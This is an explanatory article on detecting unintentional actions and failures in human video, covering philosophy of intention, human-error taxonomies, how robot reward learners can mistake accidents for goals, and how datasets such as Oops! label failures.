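# Detecting Unintentional Actions and Failures in Human Video as Evidence of Intent

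## What is an unintentional action, and why should a machine that learns from video care?

An unintentional action is the part of a video in which what happens to a person, or because of them, is no longer what they were trying to do. Detecting it is a problem in computer vision, the branch of computer science concerned with extracting information from images and video. A program has to judge from footage whether a person's action is going as intended and, if it stops doing so, find the point where that happens. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) set this task in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* and released a collection of amateur "fail" videos to test programs on it. The problem also matters in robotics, because some robots now learn what to aim for from videos of people, and people in videos trip, spill things and miss.

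In one *Oops!* clip, a person on a raft means to jump off but trips and falls into the sea. The clip involves four things that are easy to confuse. The movement is what the body does from frame to frame, here the approach, the stumble and the fall. The goal is to jump off the raft, the outcome is that the person ends up in the water, and the cause of failure is the trip. The camera records the movement and the outcome, but a viewer has to infer the goal and often the cause.

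The outcome is also almost what the person wanted, since a clean jump would have put them in the sea too. The last frame could therefore look like the end of a successful jump, and only the way the person got there shows that it was an accident.

### Intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three forms of intention: intention for the future (to go swimming this afternoon), the intention with which someone acts (walking to the edge in order to jump), and intentional action itself (jumping, and meaning to). The second matters most for video. A person's goal is whatever they are acting to bring about, and they can have that goal even if they never achieve it. In the entry's example, someone hit by a car as they step off the kerb was still crossing the road.

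Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) founded the modern philosophy of action. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), she held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the agent did not know they were doing the thing, or knew only because they noticed it happening. The person on the raft could say why they walked to the edge. If asked why they tripped, they would say something like "I didn't mean to", because they found out about the trip much as a bystander did. A program has to guess these answers from the footage alone.

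Anscombe's other point, that actions are intentional only "under a description", causes more trouble. Oedipus struck a man on purpose without knowing the man was his father, so the same blow was intentional as "striking a man" but not as "striking his father". Donald Davidson took up the idea. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells, someone flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. Davidson counts one bodily movement with three true descriptions. The person flipped the switch and turned on the light intentionally, but alerted the burglar without meaning to.

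So whether "intentional" applies to a clip depends on how we describe what the person is doing, unlike "blurry" or "outdoors", which depend on the footage alone. An annotator who marks the light-switch clip as intentional has chosen one of the descriptions without stating it. A machine that used only the order of events could list alerting burglars among the person's aims, since the pixels support that as much as they support turning on lights.

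An action can be unintentional even when the person wanted the result, as another of Davidson's cases shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His wanting the result caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. In the raft clip, a milder case of the same sort, the person wanted to be in the water, set off for it, and got there by accident. Harry Frankfurt proposed that a person acting intentionally not only starts the movement but keeps guiding it while it happens. This proposal suits video rather well, because guidance can stop from one second to the next. The moment it stops is close to the onset of failure that detectors look for, which is when an action stops going as intended.

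In computer vision, "unintentional action" covers both things people do without meaning to, such as alerting a burglar, and things that happen to them, such as being thrown off a raft by a wave. A philosopher would use the term more narrowly, because the second kind is arguably not action at all.

### Slips, mistakes and bad luck

The same splash can have quite different causes. James Reason, a psychologist who became an authority on error in aviation and other dangerous industries, sorts them in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* by asking three questions in order:

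1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error.
2. Did the action go as planned? If not, it was a slip, or a lapse if memory was at fault.
3. Did the action, carried out as planned, bring the result the person wanted? If not, it was probably a mistake.

A slip is a failure to carry out a plan as intended, such as a trip, stumble or fumble. A mistake is a failure of planning or knowledge, in which the person does what they meant to do but it is the wrong thing for their goal. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, while a junior doctor who leaves a dose unadjusted, not knowing that patients with kidney disease need a different one, has made a mistake. One episode can include both, because Reason's 1990 definition of a slip, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient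 Safety and Quality Improvement*, applies whether or not the plan was good. For example, someone who tries to carry a wardrobe down a ladder alone has made a mistake, and if they miss a rung on the way, they have also slipped.

Reason's working definition of error, which Darby (2014) quotes in *Error Messages* from a later book, covers plans that fail "without the intervention of some chance agency". If falling space debris strikes a pedestrian crossing the street, the pedestrian fails to reach the other side but has made no error. The definition therefore excludes outside interference, such as a shove or a bird swooping in, and plain bad luck, where the plan was sound and the person carried it out properly but it still failed. Reason also does not count a lucky success as correct performance, as when a golfer slices the ball into a tree and it bounces onto the green.

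A failed attempt is a recording in which someone pursued a goal and did not reach it, whatever the cause, so this category is wider than that of errors.

Computer-vision researchers do not always classify errors as Reason does. Epstein and colleagues also distinguish faults of execution from faults of planning, but they list physical interference and limited knowledge under execution. In Reason's scheme, limited knowledge produces mistakes, which are faults of planning, and chance interference is not an error. Readers of both literatures therefore have to check which meaning a paper uses.

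Unintentional actions vary greatly in how much they show in the movement itself. Trips and fumbles show because the body visibly loses control. Interference usually shows too, provided that whatever interferes is in the frame. Absent-minded slips often do not. Darby recounts that Reason's interest in error began one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he was making tea, his cat howled for food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. The spooning need not have been clumsy, and on silent film it could look flawless to anyone who did not know what belongs in a teapot. Reason estimated that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intact, well-organised sequences that belong to some other activity, as this one was.

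Mistakes are visible only in the outcome, if at all, because the person moves exactly as they meant to. Reason warns that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain open to debate even after someone has spotted them. Bad luck is similar. A program that watches bodies for loss of control can therefore at best detect clumsiness and collisions. If a man confidently saws through the branch he is sitting on, the program can't detect a problem until the branch breaks.

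### Rewards learned from video

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a way to distinguish good trials from bad ones. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or behaviour a number, which the robot tries to maximise. Engineers have traditionally written these rules by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of putting a bowl on a plate, where the rule might combine the remaining distance to the target with a check that the bowl is resting on the plate and the gripper is open. Each new task needs another rule, so the work grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on.

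A reward learner infers a reward function, which is a rule for scoring behaviour, from recordings of a task. The robot then practises against that rule. The score means different things in different systems. Liang and colleagues, who sorted 114 recent robot reward models, point out that some estimate whether a task is finished, while others estimate which of two attempts was better or what the robot can still achieve from its current state.

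A progress estimator is a model that scores how far along a task is in a given video frame. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* why such scores are useful. A signal that arrives only at the end of a task shows whether the robot succeeded, but not how the steps in between went. In a long task, where success is rare at first, the robot may make many decisions before it receives any useful feedback. A progress score can show whether the last movement helped, did nothing, or undid earlier work.

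The scores have to come from somewhere, and a common source is the clock. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, describe the usual recipe, which they themselves criticise. It takes the last frame of a demonstration as the goal and charges a fixed cost for every frame before it. If the last frame has number T and the cost is one per frame, the value of frame t is

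V(t) = −(T − t).

In a video with T = 300, the first frame scores −300, the frame halfway through scores −150 and the last scores 0. A model trained on many such videos learns to predict a frame's score from the image alone. Given an image from a robot's camera, the model estimates how many frames of human work remain, and the robot can earn reward whenever that number falls. *TimeRewarder* (2025) belongs to this family of systems. It learns from the timing of frames in videos with no record of the actions taken, so nobody has to write the reward by hand.

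The recipe assumes that later frames are closer to completion than earlier ones. This is true when a demonstration progresses steadily. But mistakes can interrupt or reverse progress, as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) notes. If a clip ends in an accident, the recipe treats the accident as the goal.

All this requires only video, so its builders look to the web. Robot recordings that include the robot's actions are expensive to collect, while videos of people are abundant. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) gives this difference as the motive for the whole line of work. But videos of people contain no commands that a robot could execute, and, as *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) stresses, human motion does not map directly onto a robot's joints. Learning a reward avoids part of this problem, because a reward can score what happened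 to the bowl and leave the robot to find its own way of making it happen.

### Success bias and the uses of failure

Success bias is the tendency of video datasets to show mostly actions that went well. Epstein and colleagues say it arises because "people are usually competent". Verghese and Atkeson similarly observe that the large collections of human video that robots learn from generally contain only successful demonstrations.

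If nearly every clip ends well, treating the last frame as the goal is nearly always right. But a model trained only on successes hasn't been trained to give failures low scores. Verghese and Atkeson warn that such a model may reward a robot for behaviour that looks like the demonstrations but doesn't have their effect. The assumption that nearly every clip ends well also depends on somebody having chosen the clips. The open web has channels devoted to people falling over, which is where the *Oops!* videos came from, and a builder who gathers footage indiscriminately will gather some of that too.

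Researchers hope to use programs that recognise failures for two purposes. The more modest is to keep accidents out of what a machine learns. Discarding every clip that contains an accident would achieve this, but would also lose any useful motion in those clips. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) observe that a robot made to imitate a whole failed video will copy the failed ending, while a robot that uses the video only as an example of what to avoid loses the approach and preparation, which may have been good. They propose keeping the motion up to the last useful point and letting an inferred goal guide the robot from there. A program must therefore identify when the action went wrong and what the person was trying to do, as well as whether the clip contains a failure.

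The more ambitious hope is that failures can teach a machine what a goal is. *Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020) starts with a picture of a person heating a wine bottle with a blowtorch. Only the heating is visible, but viewers understand at once that the person wants to open the bottle. Developmental psychologists have found that children reason about goals in this way before they turn two. Epstein and Vondrick note that children learn about goals partly from watching failed attempts, and they conjecture that machines need examples of failure too. To see why failures could help, suppose that the cork comes out in every blowtorch video. A machine then can't tell whether the person wants to heat the bottle or open it, because both goals fit the footage equally well. If the bottle gets hot but the cork stays in and the person keeps trying, the video is evidence that the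 goal was to open it.

Epstein and Vondrick probably go too far in calling failures necessary for distinguishing an action from its goal. Videos of people successfully opening bottles with corkscrews, shoes and blowtorches would also suggest that the shared goal is to open the bottle. Failures add cases in which the person completes the action but doesn't achieve the goal, though not every failure is like this. When someone trips on a raft while trying to jump, both the jump and its purpose fail, so the clip does little to separate them. Mistakes and bad luck separate them clearly, but these failures are also the least visible in the person's movement.

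## How does an accident end up as a goal in a learned reward?

An accident becomes a goal when a learner treats the way a video ended as the outcome the person wanted. Different learners make this mistake in different ways, which are easier to compare using an invented clip. A woman carries a birthday cake across a kitchen towards a table. At second 6, her foot catches the edge of a rug. By second 7, she and the cake are on the floor, and she stays there until the recording stops at second 10. The scores for this clip below are illustrations, not measurements.

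### Scores that follow the clock

Many progress estimators put frame order on a scale from 0 to 1. The target for frame t in a clip of T frames is

p(t) = t/T.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses this target for expert demonstrations but gives unlabelled failures no progress target. On the kitchen clip, the target would be 0 at the start, 0.6 just before the woman trips, 0.7 when she lands and 1.0 at the end. A robot rewarded for increases in this score would receive 0.6 for carrying the cake as far as the rug and another 0.4 for falling over and staying down.

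A model that scores single images doesn't receive the time of each frame, and the floor looks much the same at second 7 as at second 10. If training penalises squared error, the score that minimises the error for these frames is the average of their targets, which is 0.85.

One might expect good clips to drown this out, but they mostly don't. Suppose the collection holds 99 successful crossings and this one accident. The successes contain no pictures of a woman lying beside a cake, so they supply no competing targets for that picture. Its score stays near 0.85 whether accidents make up 1 per cent of the clips or half of them. A frame from a successful clip with the cake four-fifths of the way to the table scores only 0.8. (A real network shares its parameters across all images, so the successes would shift the floor's score somewhat, in a direction that is hard to predict.)

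The harm this does depends on what other rewards the robot receives. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds the change in predicted progress to a separate reward for finishing the task and sets the progress score to zero once the episode is over, so the robot loses at the end whatever it gained by falling. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that additions of this form never change which behaviour is best. The false credit can still slow learning, because for a while it rewards the movements that lost the progress. If the progress score is the robot's only reward, nothing corrects the false credit, and the robot is rewarded more for ending up on the floor than for taking the last few steps to the table.

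Most of the published cases document a similar fault, in which a model that learned from successes keeps raising its score while a robot fails. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three robot reward models on such footage. In one video, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spills some outside the plate, and two of the models gave rising scores throughout the spill. In another, the instruction was to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models still gave high scores.

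The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a larger test of 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The evaluators range from specialised reward models to general ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. On most of the attempts in which progress reversed or the task stayed unfinished, nearly two-thirds of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. However, when a robot shelving books knocked the shelf over, five of the nine evaluators plotted for that video lowered their scores, while two finished with higher scores than before the crash.

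A popular test hides this problem because it measures how well a model's scores correlate with frame order, usually on successful videos. Liang and colleagues ran a control that ignored the images and reported only the time. It scored a perfect 1.000, higher than every real evaluator, but never detected a loss of progress. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) also warn in *TOPReward* that the measure captures only temporal order.

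### The last frame as a picture of the goal

Other methods ignore the order of the frames and learn only to recognize what the scene looks like when a video ends. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues train one part of their model this way on expert recordings, labeling the last frame as success and every earlier frame as not yet successful. The last frame has to be chosen carefully because operators sometimes left the camera running after the robot had finished, so the researchers checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

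This rule scores the kitchen clip more harshly than the clock does. At one frame per second, the woman appears on the floor in four frames, one labelled as success and three not, so their average label is 0.25. The frames of her walking with the cake intact all get 0. A robot that hasn't yet reached the table would therefore get its first reward by falling over. A learner that stores last frames as goal pictures and rewards resemblance to them would give the highest reward for ending up on the floor.

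The same rule can be right by luck: the last frame of the raft clip is a fair picture of what the jumper wanted.

### Outcomes treated as choices

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Since people don't always do what is best for them, researchers commonly assume that a person is noisily rational, meaning that better options are more likely but not certain. If the learner applies this assumption directly to outcomes, the probability of outcome o is

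P(o) ∝ exp(β R(o)),

where R(o) is the reward and β measures how reliably the person gets what they prefer. At β = 0 the outcomes are random, and at a very high β the best one nearly always happens.

Now suppose that 100 people carry cakes across the kitchen and 10 of them fall. Dividing one probability by the other gives

exp(β [R(table) − R(floor)]) = 0.9/0.1 = 9,

so that

R(table) − R(floor) = ln(9)/β ≈ 2.2/β.

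The learner does rank the table above the floor, but the size of the gap depends only on how often people fall, not on how much they mind. Suppose nine in ten of the same people walk round the left side of a chair and one in ten round the right. The formula gives the same gap of 2.2/β, so the learned reward treats falling and ruining the cake as no worse than taking the less common way round a chair.

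The gap also depends on how the clips were selected. In a collection of fail videos where 95 of every 100 crossings end in a fall, the gap is ln(5/95)/β, or about −2.9/β, so the learned reward is higher for falling than for crossing safely.

A learner can avoid this if it knows which actions people took and how likely each outcome was after each action (the dynamics). People choose to walk; they don't choose whether the rug catches their foot. The noisy choice then applies to the action a, through the average reward it can expect:

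P(a) ∝ exp(β Σ P(o|a) R(o)).

If anyone who crosses this kitchen has a 10 per cent chance of falling, ten falls in a hundred crossings are what we would expect by chance, and they are no evidence that anyone wanted to fall. The evidence about the reward for falling comes instead from the decision to cross. If reaching the table has a reward of 1 and staying put has a reward of 0, a fully rational person crosses when 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × R(floor) is above 0, which holds for any R(floor) above −9. The footage would therefore look the same even if a fall were almost nine times as bad as reaching the table is good. To narrow that range, the learner needs footage of people choosing between risky and careful ways of crossing.

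The dynamics also have to enter the formula in the right place. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an early and simple method, gives each course of events a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For settings with chance in them, a tempting extension multiplies in the probabilities from the dynamics, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a version with such a term. In the kitchen this means

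0.9 exp(β R(table)) : 0.1 exp(β R(floor)) = 0.9 : 0.1,

which holds only if the two rewards are equal. The gap has shrunk from 2.2/β to nothing. Gleave and Toyer explain why: the formula works as if people could pay a "log cost" to pick the outcome they like. The cake carriers fell exactly as often as chance dictates, so in this model they didn't care enough to pay.

Their example has a safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a reward of −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, yet the model can predict that people take it, because it lowers the lucky outcome's score by only ln(2), about 0.7, for being down to chance. Maximum causal entropy, the later method that Gleave and Toyer recommend, makes each action depend only on what the person could know at the time and treats the rest as chance.

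Video usually supplies neither the actions people take nor the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to those actions. Steinhardt and Evans raise this objection to learning human values from YouTube, because standard methods assume that someone has recorded each situation with the action taken in it and that the learner knows the dynamics. Both assumptions are reasonable for a driver in an instrumented car. The kitchen clip, however, shows only a body going down. The learner has to find out whether the woman lay down (an action) or tripped (an event) before it can use the formula.

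Off-the-shelf action-recognition software doesn't settle whether a movement was intentional. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Labelling the blow as an action already assumes that it reflects what he values. More video would help a learner estimate how often people fall while crossing a room, but only once it had separated the people who fell from those who got down to play with a dog.

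### Why more data helps with slips but not with mistakes

More footage doesn't correct the learner that treats outcomes as choices. With 100,000 crossings and 10,000 falls, it only estimates 2.2/β more precisely. More data helps when errors are random and the learner averages them. If people try to set the cake in the middle of the table and miss by about 5 centimetres in random directions, the average of 100 placements will be only about half a centimetre off. Causal-entropy methods treat actions similarly, modelling a demonstrator's poor moves as random.

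If a crooked tablecloth leads everyone to put the cake 5 centimetres too far left, the average position will be 5 centimetres too far left however many people try. Mistakes of planning or knowledge are often consistent in the same way, so averaging doesn't remove them. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew the opening hours would infer that they wanted a walk. Similarly, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting would infer that someone who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them.

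They also ran a small simulation in which more data made the inference worse. Alice has nine days to do a tedious but valuable task and puts it off until the last one. By the sixth day, a model that allowed only for random error assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it, the model's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain her behaviour only as a large amount of random error. A second model, which allowed for procrastination, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

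So the way to correct a systematic error is to model the person better. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) tested this with simulated users who misunderstood what their controls did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed on their demonstrations, but it recovered accurate rewards once the researchers estimated the users' false beliefs and included them in the model. Nobody has a complete model of this kind for people in general. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that human behaviour is much more complex than any of the usual models, including noisy rationality, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

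A model can also learn how behaviour relates to reward from examples in which the reward is known. After such training, the method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) inferred pick-and-place goals from gestures that reached towards the target without picking anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for those trained on the true rewards. Fail videos don't come with the known rewards that this training requires.

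### Five repairs

Suppose now that a detector flags the kitchen clip and correctly puts the onset of failure at second 6. A builder could respond in at least five ways. For a progress estimator, the clip then supplies these training targets:

| Repair | Second 6, on the brink | Second 10, on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Discard the clip | none | none |
| Cut it at the onset | 1.0 | none |
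| Use the rest as a negative example | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rank it below a success | an order only | an order only |
| Give the rest a weight of 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0, at a fifth of the weight |

Discarding the clip requires only a yes-or-no verdict on whether it shows a failure. This removes the false score of 1.0, but also six seconds of competent carrying. More footage is lost on tasks where people fail more often. If beginners land a skateboard trick one time in ten, nine-tenths of their footage is discarded. Discarding also brings back the weakness of training only on successes, because no example teaches the reward to score the floor low, and a robot that later ends up there could receive a high score.

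Cutting the clip before the fall keeps the good six seconds but makes the brink of the fall the last frame. Its target rises from 0.6 to 1.0, so a frame of a woman with one foot under a rug is labeled as a finished task. Going back to 0.6 isn't quite right either, because the original ten seconds only reflect how long the camera ran. If she would have reached the table at second 8, the target should be 0.75, but calculating that requires knowing where she was going. This is why Idrees and Choi add an inferred goal to the motion they keep. Given the choice, a builder should cut early rather than late, because a cut one second early loses a second of walking, while a cut one second late gives a score of 1.0 to a frame of her on the floor.

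The rest of the clip can serve as a negative example, with a target of 0 from the trip onwards. *RoboValue* (2026) argues for locating the failure because the learner can then keep the correct segments and apply negative feedback to the error. Of the five, this does most to correct the floor's score, but a target of 0 is crude. The opening frame also has a target of 0, so a ruined cake counts as no worse than not having set out. If the woman saves the cake and gets up at second 8, her recovery also gets 0. If the builder marks the whole clip as negative, the score for the good carrying drops too, since a frame that scores 0.6 in a success and 0 here averages 0.3 when the two are equally common.

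People who train a reward model without footage of real failures often play successful videos backwards to create negative examples. If the original shows a woman carrying a cake, the reversed video shows her walking backwards with the cake still intact. As Liang and colleagues note, a real drop unfolds forwards in time, so a model can learn to give reversed videos low scores without learning that dropping the cake is a failure.

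Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues train their model to prefer a successful attempt to a failed one at the same task, which avoids having to put a number on the failure. But the model can satisfy that ranking by scoring the success 1.0 and the fall 0.99, or by lowering the score equally across all ten seconds of the failed attempt. Nie and colleagues object that comparing whole attempts doesn't show when progress was lost. They compare moments within one attempt instead, so the moment when the woman is on the floor must score lower than the moment just before she falls. This again requires finding when the fall begins. Ranking whole clips requires a success at the same task, so somebody must already know that the woman was heading for the table. Robot recordings usually come with a written instruction that states the task, but a fail video from the web may not.

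The builder can allow for uncertainty in the detector's output by weighting frames. If the detector's confidence that everything after second 6 is unintentional is 80 per cent, the builder gives each of those frames a weight of 0.2. This has surprisingly little effect on the progress estimator. Every picture of the floor has the same reduced weight and no other pictures affect the floor's average, so the average for single images is still 0.85. Weighting works better in the outcome-based calculation, where ten falls count as two and the gap grows from 2.2/β to ln(90/2)/β, about 3.8/β. To get a similar benefit in the progress estimator, the builder has to multiply the target itself by 0.2, which lowers the floor's average to 0.17. False alarms then do more damage, because a goalkeeper who dives on purpose and ends up on the ground with the ball would lose four-fifths of the credit for a save.

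## Which videos record accidents, and what do their labels mean?

Much of the research on detecting accidents trains programs on one collection of videos, *Oops!*. Its labels mark when people watching thought an action started to go wrong. Labels in other collections record whether an attempt succeeded, whether a viewer felt surprised, or whether an event was unusual. A clip can fit one of these labels and not another, though researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

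### The making of *Oops!*

Epstein and colleagues started with YouTube compilations. Because a compilation joins unrelated clips, they used software to cut it wherever the scene seemed to change. They discarded pieces shorter than 3 seconds, which were unlikely to show a whole event, and pieces longer than 30 seconds, which probably contained a scene change the software had missed. The remaining clips have a median length of 7.6 seconds.

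Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then watched each clip. Each worker judged whether the clip contained unintentional action and marked the moment when failure started. Epstein and colleagues also treat that moment as the point where the action becomes unintentional. They dropped a clip if most of its workers saw no failure, or if the failure came at the very beginning or end, which suggested the clip had been cut badly. They also labelled a small set themselves and used it to catch careless work.

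The three marks typically lie close together, with a median standard deviation of about half a second, which Epstein and colleagues reasonably call high agreement. But that deviation is twice the quarter-second tolerance in the stricter of their two tests of localization accuracy. Localization accuracy is the share of videos where a program's predicted onset falls close enough to a human's.

Some clips have no single right answer because more than one thing goes wrong. In one, a car hits another car and then a pedestrian. In another, someone falls into a fountain and falls again on the way out. Epstein and colleagues therefore accept a prediction near any of the workers' marks.

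The labels also depend on how a movement looks, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they intended. Epstein and colleagues note that someone who sits down slowly seems to do so on purpose, while someone who drops suddenly into a seat seems to have had an accident.

### From one mark to three labels

Zatsarynna, Abu Farha and Gall (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction*, describe how a single onset becomes many training labels. A program slides a one-second window along the video in quarter-second steps. It labels a window intentional if it ends before the onset, transitional if it straddles the onset, and unintentional if it comes later.

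For the ten-second kitchen clip, in which the woman trips at second 6, this rule gives 21 intentional windows, 3 transitional and 13 unintentional (if the window ending exactly at second 6 counts as intentional). Every window that starts after the trip is labelled unintentional, even if she gets up at second 8 and deliberately starts wiping the floor. In practice "unintentional" means "after the accident began", and a program could get many of these windows right by recognising the aftermath.

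The "intentional" label is also limited, because the researchers removed clips in which most workers saw no failure. Every window labelled "intentional" therefore comes from the lead-up to a failure, and no labelled clip is supposed to show someone succeeding at what they set out to do. Zatsarynna and colleagues also warn that fail compilations favour particular actions and scenes, and that the position of the onset is biased. Removing clips with a failure near either end must have increased the bias in onset position.

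### How many videos?

Epstein and colleagues report 20,338 videos, with 7,368 labelled for training and 6,739 for testing. They kept the labelled training set small on purpose to test self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as guessing a video's playback speed.

Later counts differ from those in the original paper. Epstein and colleagues' web page for the dataset gives 20,723 videos. Zatsarynna and colleagues report the same total, with 6,065 labelled for training and 4,711 for testing. *SPIKE-RL* (Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,791 test videos. The totals differ by only 2 per cent, but the test set in these later papers is about 30 per cent smaller than the original, so two scores on "the *Oops!* test set" may come from different sets of clips.

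Zatsarynna and colleagues also found that a substantial number of videos contain several unrelated scenes because the automatic cutting had failed. If a skateboarder's fall is followed by an unrelated wedding scene, for example, the start of the wedding counts as unintentional. They trained a separate network to find missed cuts and left the affected videos out of their self-supervised training, but kept them in the labelled sets so that their scores would remain comparable with earlier ones.

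### Attempts that succeed or fail

Parmar and Morris (2021), in *Win-Fail Action Recognition*, instead labeled clips by whether the person completed the task they had set out to do. They collected 817 pairs of clips, each with a successful and a failed attempt at the same activity. Of these, 302 pairs come from party games, 258 from internet videos of things like skateboarding and walking on hands, 135 from trick shots and 122 from stunts. Half the clips show success, so a program that always predicted failure would be right only half the time.

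Parmar and Morris left out celebrations and signs of disappointment because these would reveal whether the action had succeeded. From the internet videos, they also left out mishaps that the person hadn't caused, such as a fan falling on someone at a desk or a pole coming loose under a dancer. They worried that a program could detect these from the sudden burst of motion rather than from the person's action. *Oops!* includes such mishaps, so programs trained on the two collections learn different definitions of failure.

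The stunt performers published the compilations themselves and indicated which attempts had failed, so those labels come from people who knew what they were trying to do. Most real accidents in these collections were labelled by strangers, who had to guess what the person in the video intended.

A "fail" label doesn't mean that anyone lost control. Someone who tries to throw a compact disc into a narrow slot from across a room may throw well and still miss by a centimetre. Trick shots generally take many attempts, so misses are normal. A throw that goes in is labelled a "win" whether it went in through skill or luck.

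Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, avoided guessing by giving crowd workers caption templates, such as picking something up, and asking them to record matching videos. The first release had more than 100,000 videos and 174 templates. Something-Something v2, which is larger, includes templates for failed attempts, such as trying to attach something that doesn't stick, and for pretending, such as pretending to pick something up.

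Here the person making the video knows the label in advance, so the failures are deliberate. A worker who films tape that doesn't stick has done what they set out to do. The pretending templates are a useful check on any program that judges by outcomes. If someone pretends to pick up a cup, the cup stays on the table as they intended, but it would also stay there if they had tried and failed to pick it up.

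### Surprising, unexpected and unusual

*FunQA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains 4,365 clips of humour, creative performances and magic. Annotators marked the part of each video during which they themselves felt amused or shocked. The label therefore describes the viewer's reaction, and it can apply to a magic trick that went exactly as planned.

Annotators had to leave intentions out of their descriptions. One wrote that a man "attempted to jump over the garbage bin", and a reviewer rejected "attempted" as speculation about his state of mind, which belonged in the separate explanation of why the clip was funny. In the corrected description, he swings forward, lands on the bin with a thud and flies off. Xie and colleagues found strong agreement on over 90 per cent of the answers they rechecked, but that doesn't show that viewers would agree on what the man was trying to do. They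 also excluded the worst accidents, those with visible bleeding, broken bones or deadly car crashes.

*Black Swan* (2024) reuses 1,655 clips from the *Oops!* test set, leaving out those with several scenes or poor agreement about the onset. It describes the contents as unexpected events, which include accidents, pranks and scares. To test whether a model can work out what happened in a hidden middle section, it cuts each clip into three parts. The first ends four-fifths of the way to the onset, and the last is the final fifth of the clip. For the woman with the cake, the middle part, or "event", would run from second 4.8 to second 8 and begin with more than a second of competent walking.

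Annotators for *Black Swan* first watched only the opening of each video and guessed what would happen next. Some of their guesses still fit after they had seen the ending, so not every event was unexpected to them.

*UAL-Bench* (Abdullah, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the broadest label, "unusual activity", which it defines as activity that departs from expected norms, much as other researchers use "anomalous". Its three test sets are 1,589 clips from *Oops!*, 172 humorous clips from *FunQA* and 75 videos of children showing repetitive behaviours associated with autism, such as spinning or flapping their arms. A child who is spinning hasn't necessarily failed at anything. The label depends on what the labeller thinks is normal and doesn't indicate what the child wants.

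Two of these collections can give different start times for the accident in the same clip. Suppose three workers mark the woman's trip at 5.5, 6.0 and 6.8 seconds, which is about the usual spread. Abdullah and colleagues would use the earliest time, 5.5, while *Black Swan* would use the average, 6.1. The 0.6-second gap is more than twice the quarter-second tolerance.

Ravi and colleagues treat *Oops!* as a test of negative surprise and *FunQA* as a test of positive surprise. They add 48 clips from the television comedy *Mr. Bean*, where every mishap is scripted and the laughter track marks the surprising moments. Testing for surprise suits their purpose, which is to help a model choose the frames worth looking at. But a program can do well on all three tests without distinguishing an accident from a joke.

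The survey *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (2025) groups *Oops!* under "action intent" with work on explaining the purpose of actions. *IntentQA* (2026) is an example of the latter, with 4,303 videos of everyday life and 16,297 questions and answers. Its videos were chosen to show the same physical action in contexts that give it different purposes. Those purposes are closer to what a reward learner needs to know, but the dataset wasn't built around failures.

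### Falls and mismatched instructions

Newer datasets make some of these distinctions more carefully. To improve alarms for people who fall and can't get up, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFall*, labelled every frame of 818 *Oops!* clips that clearly show a fall with one of 16 classes. "Fall" means an uncontrolled descent, and "lie down" means an intentional one. They also separated "fallen" from "lying", because an alarm that confuses the two would go off when someone is just resting.

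These labels divide the video of the woman with the cake into walking, falling, having fallen and standing up. Her recovery gets its own label instead of counting as part of the accident. This is a clear improvement on marking a single onset, but it works only for falls. If she had dropped the cake without falling, no class would cover the accident.

Schneider and colleagues also combine eight older datasets in which volunteers fell on purpose, with safety equipment, and give these recordings the same "fall" label. The volunteers meant to go down, so the label can only refer to how controlled the descent was or looked. Acted falls are an imperfect substitute for real ones. On a measure that penalises both missed falls and false alarms, a model trained on one of the staged datasets scored a perfect 100 on other recordings from that dataset but only 58.8 on the *Oops!* falls. The acting may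 not be the main reason for the drop, since the rooms and cameras also differed.

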